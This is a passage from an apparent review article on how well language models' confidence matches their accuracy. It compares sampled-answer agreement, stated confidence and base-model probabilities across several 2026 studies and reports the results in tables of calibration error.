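In symbols, let *p*(*z* | *x*) be the probability of the string *z* as a reply to question *x*. The probability of a meaning *k* is the sum over all the strings that express it, and the confidence is the largest such sum:

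$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \text{ means } k} p(z \mid x), \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k \pi_x(k)$$

If 85% of a model's sampled answers to "What is the capital of France?" agree, its confidence is 0.85. A model is calibrated in this sense if, on questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

Grouping the answers usually requires a second language model to classify answers such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as the same. If it puts equivalent answers in separate groups, the measured confidence is too low, and if it groups different answers together, the confidence is too high.

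Using the largest group's share as the confidence also biases it upward, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model gives two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, the larger group's average share is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. In the two-answer example, this gives the correct average of 0.5. The method underestimates confidence when the answer chosen from the first half isn't the model's most probable one, and this bias is smaller than the upward one only if the top two answers are almost equally probable. With 50 samples, the method gave a lower ECE in all 15 of their comparisons, but never by more than 0.02.

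### Base models are calibrated on short answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues, reports the largest test of this kind on base models. They tested base and post-trained Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the maths problems, after step-by-step reasoning. They ran more than 650 evaluations, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset and 50 samples per question.

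Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, even on the difficult questions in SimpleQA. None of these questions came with a list of options, so good calibration doesn't depend on one. Calibration differed little between phrases and sentences, although sentences allow many more wordings.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the same Mistral 7B models that He and colleagues had tested with letters, and found a similar result, with much worse calibration after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Post-training can therefore cause overconfidence in free-text answers as well as in letter probabilities.

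Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. For example, if 60 of every 100 chains of reasoning reach the right number and the other 40 scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer will be right on almost every such question, but the model's confidence in it will be only 60%. That figure is accurate for a single response, which will be right 60% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

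### Anticipating the meaning of an answer

The theory of pretraining predicts that a model will be calibrated where it could easily learn any correction to its confidence that would lower its loss. That correction is harder to make for a free-text answer than for a letter. Suppose a base model gives a total probability of 0.70 to answers that mean "Mercury" on questions where it's right 60% of the time. It should lower the total to 0.60, but it outputs only next-token probabilities, so it has to spread the change over the tokens of the answer.

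Let *s* be the answer so far, *t* a possible next token, and *g*(*s*, *t*) the chance that an answer beginning with *s* and *t* will end up meaning Mercury. The corrected probability of *t* is then

$$p'(t \mid s) \propto p(t \mid s)\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g(s,t)\bigr]$$

where τ is about −0.44, as it was for a single letter. If the first token is "Mercury", *g* is 1, and if it's "Venus", *g* is 0. An answer that starts with "The" could still go either way, so *g* might be 0.70. After rescaling, the correction multiplies the probability of "Mercury" by 0.86 and that of "Venus" by 1.33, and leaves "The" as it was. If the answer does start with "The", the model has to make the correction later, when it gets to the planet's name.

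To do this, the model needs to estimate, from the first token onward, how likely its answer is to mean Mercury. It can do so without determining whether Mercury is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make such corrections if it had access to *g*. They conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the meaning of its answer before writing it. This seems easy enough for a short factual answer, but in a long calculation the model usually can't predict the result until it has worked through the steps, which would explain why reasoning spoils calibration.

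They tested the conjecture with five base Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K. For each model and style of answer, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the network, to give the original model's final answers straight after the question, with the same frequencies. They trained it on the original model's 50 answers to each question, right or wrong, so the test needed no answer key.

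Where the adapter's predictions were poor, the original model also tended to be badly calibrated. This happened with step-by-step reasoning, as expected, but also when the smallest model answered in sentences. The second case makes the correlation stronger evidence, because reasoning might harm calibration for some other reason. The results are encouraging support for the conjecture but not proof, since they consist of only 15 points from one family of models and one dataset.

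The condition requires a limited form of self-knowledge, since the model has to anticipate what it will say. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) requires more self-knowledge, because it predicts whether the answer will be correct. A base model can meet the condition on questions it usually gets wrong, provided its answers vary enough.

### Long answers from post-trained models

Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses from 12 post-trained models, some of them reasoning models. They left out base models, which they found too poor at the task. They compared four measures of confidence on the same responses: a stated percentage, P(True), the product of token confidences described above, and the share of 10 samples that reached the same final answer.

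Only repeated sampling gave well-calibrated confidence. The percentages that models stated were mostly high whether or not the answer was right. P(True) was close to 1 for many models, which the researchers attribute to the collapse of token probabilities after post-training. Sampling may avoid this problem because each response can follow different reasoning, so the final answers can differ even if the model is nearly certain by the time it gives each one.

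The result is surprising because both post-training and step-by-step reasoning often damaged this kind of calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. Müller and colleagues say their finding extends the earlier one to long, many-step answers, but the earlier tests found poor calibration when models solved maths problems step by step.

The design probably accounts for part of the disagreement. About 87% of the responses were to multiple-choice questions, for which the models reasoned in free text but judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. Only the calculation problems, with 90,000 responses, had open-ended answers.

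Scoring a separate verdict on each option makes a consistent mistake look less serious. If a model accepts one wrong option out of four and rejects the rest, two of its four verdicts are still right, because it rejects the two other wrong options. A model that chooses the right option on 48% of questions would get 74% of its verdicts right. If 89% of its samples agree on average, it is overconfident by 41 points when scored on its chosen letter, but by only 15 points when scored on its verdicts.

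Those two percentages come from GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the expert science questions that Müller and colleagues also used. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected. GPT-4.1's sampled-answer confidence had an ECE of 0.41. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the entries, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

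The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, with an ECE of 0.30. When the prompt asked it to reason first, its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the same group without reasoning. So reasoning may also have improved the models' calibration in Müller and colleagues' tests. Course members wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but GPT-4.1's ECE was again 0.41 when Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and version.

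Open questions give no better a picture. Wang, Xiao and colleagues sampled five commercial models 50 times per question on SimpleQA, on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. With the held-out method, the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. These are the results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, sampled answers | ECE, stated confidence |
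|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Sampling was better than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, which agrees with Müller and colleagues' ranking of the methods. But it's hard to call these models well calibrated. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 84% of the time on average, and that answer was right on 48% of the questions. Base models were well calibrated on the same dataset in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, so post-training is the most obvious explanation, though the two groups of models differ in other ways.

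### When the same mistake keeps coming back

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Müller and colleagues name this as one way their preferred measure could fail. They found no sign that it was a systematic problem in their tests, but it clearly was one in Ding's data.

Reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the network the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with an unlimited range of answers, the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning as without it.

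Suppose a model gets a calculation wrong and its 50 answers scatter over 20 numbers. The low agreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. If reasoning leads 40 of the 50 samples to the same wrong number, the confidence is 80% and the wrong answer looks reliable. Overall calibration may still improve if reasoning also corrects many answers, so Althoubi's result doesn't contradict the lower ECE that Ding found with reasoning.

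Agreement among a model's samples is still informative in many settings. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, but notes that it isn't itself a probability of being right. Developers can also train models so that agreement follows correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes combining a reward for this with one for correct answers.

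### Using the base model to correct the chatbot

Since base models are better calibrated, they might help correct the models built from them. Tan, Yang and colleagues (*BaseCal*, 2026) had a post-trained model write an answer, then averaged the probabilities its base model assigned to the tokens of that answer. This takes one extra pass through the base model and no repeated sampling. The table compares the ECE of this average with the ECE of the post-trained model's own average token probability on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

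| Post-trained model | TriviaQA, own average | TriviaQA, base model's average | Natural Questions, own average | Natural Questions, base model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The base model's probabilities were better calibrated in every comparison, but they were still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions. The theory behind sampled-answer confidence doesn't cover this measure, which is an average over tokens. That average depends on how predictable the wording is, so even a perfectly calibrated base model's average need not equal its accuracy.

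Tan and colleagues also avoided the extra pass by training a linear map from the post-trained model's final-layer activity to that of its base model, then applying the base model's output layer. Training the map required questions but not their correct answers. The method recovered most of the improvement, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.039 for Llama, 0.139 for Qwen and 0.031 for Olmo. Post-training had evidently not erased the information behind the better-calibrated probabilities, since a linear map could recover much of it.

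The map also worked about as well on datasets it hadn't been trained on. Temperature scaling, which does need correct answers, had an ECE about 0.09 higher on average when the researchers moved it to another dataset.

### Questions with several right answers

Repeated sampling measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers differ, which is a mistake when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose someone asks for an over-the-counter drug for headaches, and a model answers ibuprofen 12 times out of 20, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. It's right 90% of the time, but its most common answer makes up only 60% of the samples.

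In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Many differed only in details, such as the range of years in a question asking for one winner of a certain award. The table shows the results for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Average sampled-answer confidence | Average stated confidence |
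|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

When questions had one right answer, average confidence was about 3 points too high. When they had six, it was 26 points too low, even though the questions were easier. Confidence fell more for the larger model because it could give more of the right answers. The drop was 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

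This doesn't contradict the theory of pretraining, which compares the model's answer with a single reference answer. If 60% of the pages that answer the headache question name ibuprofen, a model that learned those frequencies should say ibuprofen 60% of the time. Its confidence matches how often pages give that answer, but a grader accepts any drug that works. A multiple-choice question avoids this mismatch if only one of the options is a suitable drug.

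Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the largest share. The headache question shows why this helps, but on the planet question, adding the probabilities of Mercury and Venus could make a model look certain when its answers are split between them. In their tests the method still gave good results on questions with one right answer. To apply it safely to a new question, though, one would want to know whether several answers can be right, which can't be determined by counting samples.

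### Why size seems to matter for letters

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models had better-calibrated letter probabilities. But when Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers of a phrase or a sentence from base models, they found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish training details.

The two results are compatible if larger models are better at using the letters. Lettered quizzes are presumably a small part of the training text, and a small model may not have learned much from them. Plain questions with short answers are closer to ordinary writing. A small model knows fewer of the answers, but when it doesn't know one, its samples can differ from each other, which keeps its confidence low.

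Model size could still affect calibration in free text when a small model can't anticipate its own answer. This may be true of the Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which was poorly calibrated when it answered maths problems in sentences.

Tan and colleagues found that calibration on free-text answers improved with model size. When base Qwen2.5 models scored their post-trained versions' answers on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.112 at 7 billion parameters to 0.044 at 72 billion. But their measure of confidence was average token probability, and the larger models' answers were probably also more accurate. If average token probability stays high at every size, rising accuracy moves closer to it and the ECE falls, even if the larger base models' probabilities are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

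A direct test would give base models of several sizes the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form, then compare the calibration of their letter probabilities with that of the shares of their sampled answers. If the format explanation is right, smaller models should be less well calibrated than larger ones only when they answer by letter.
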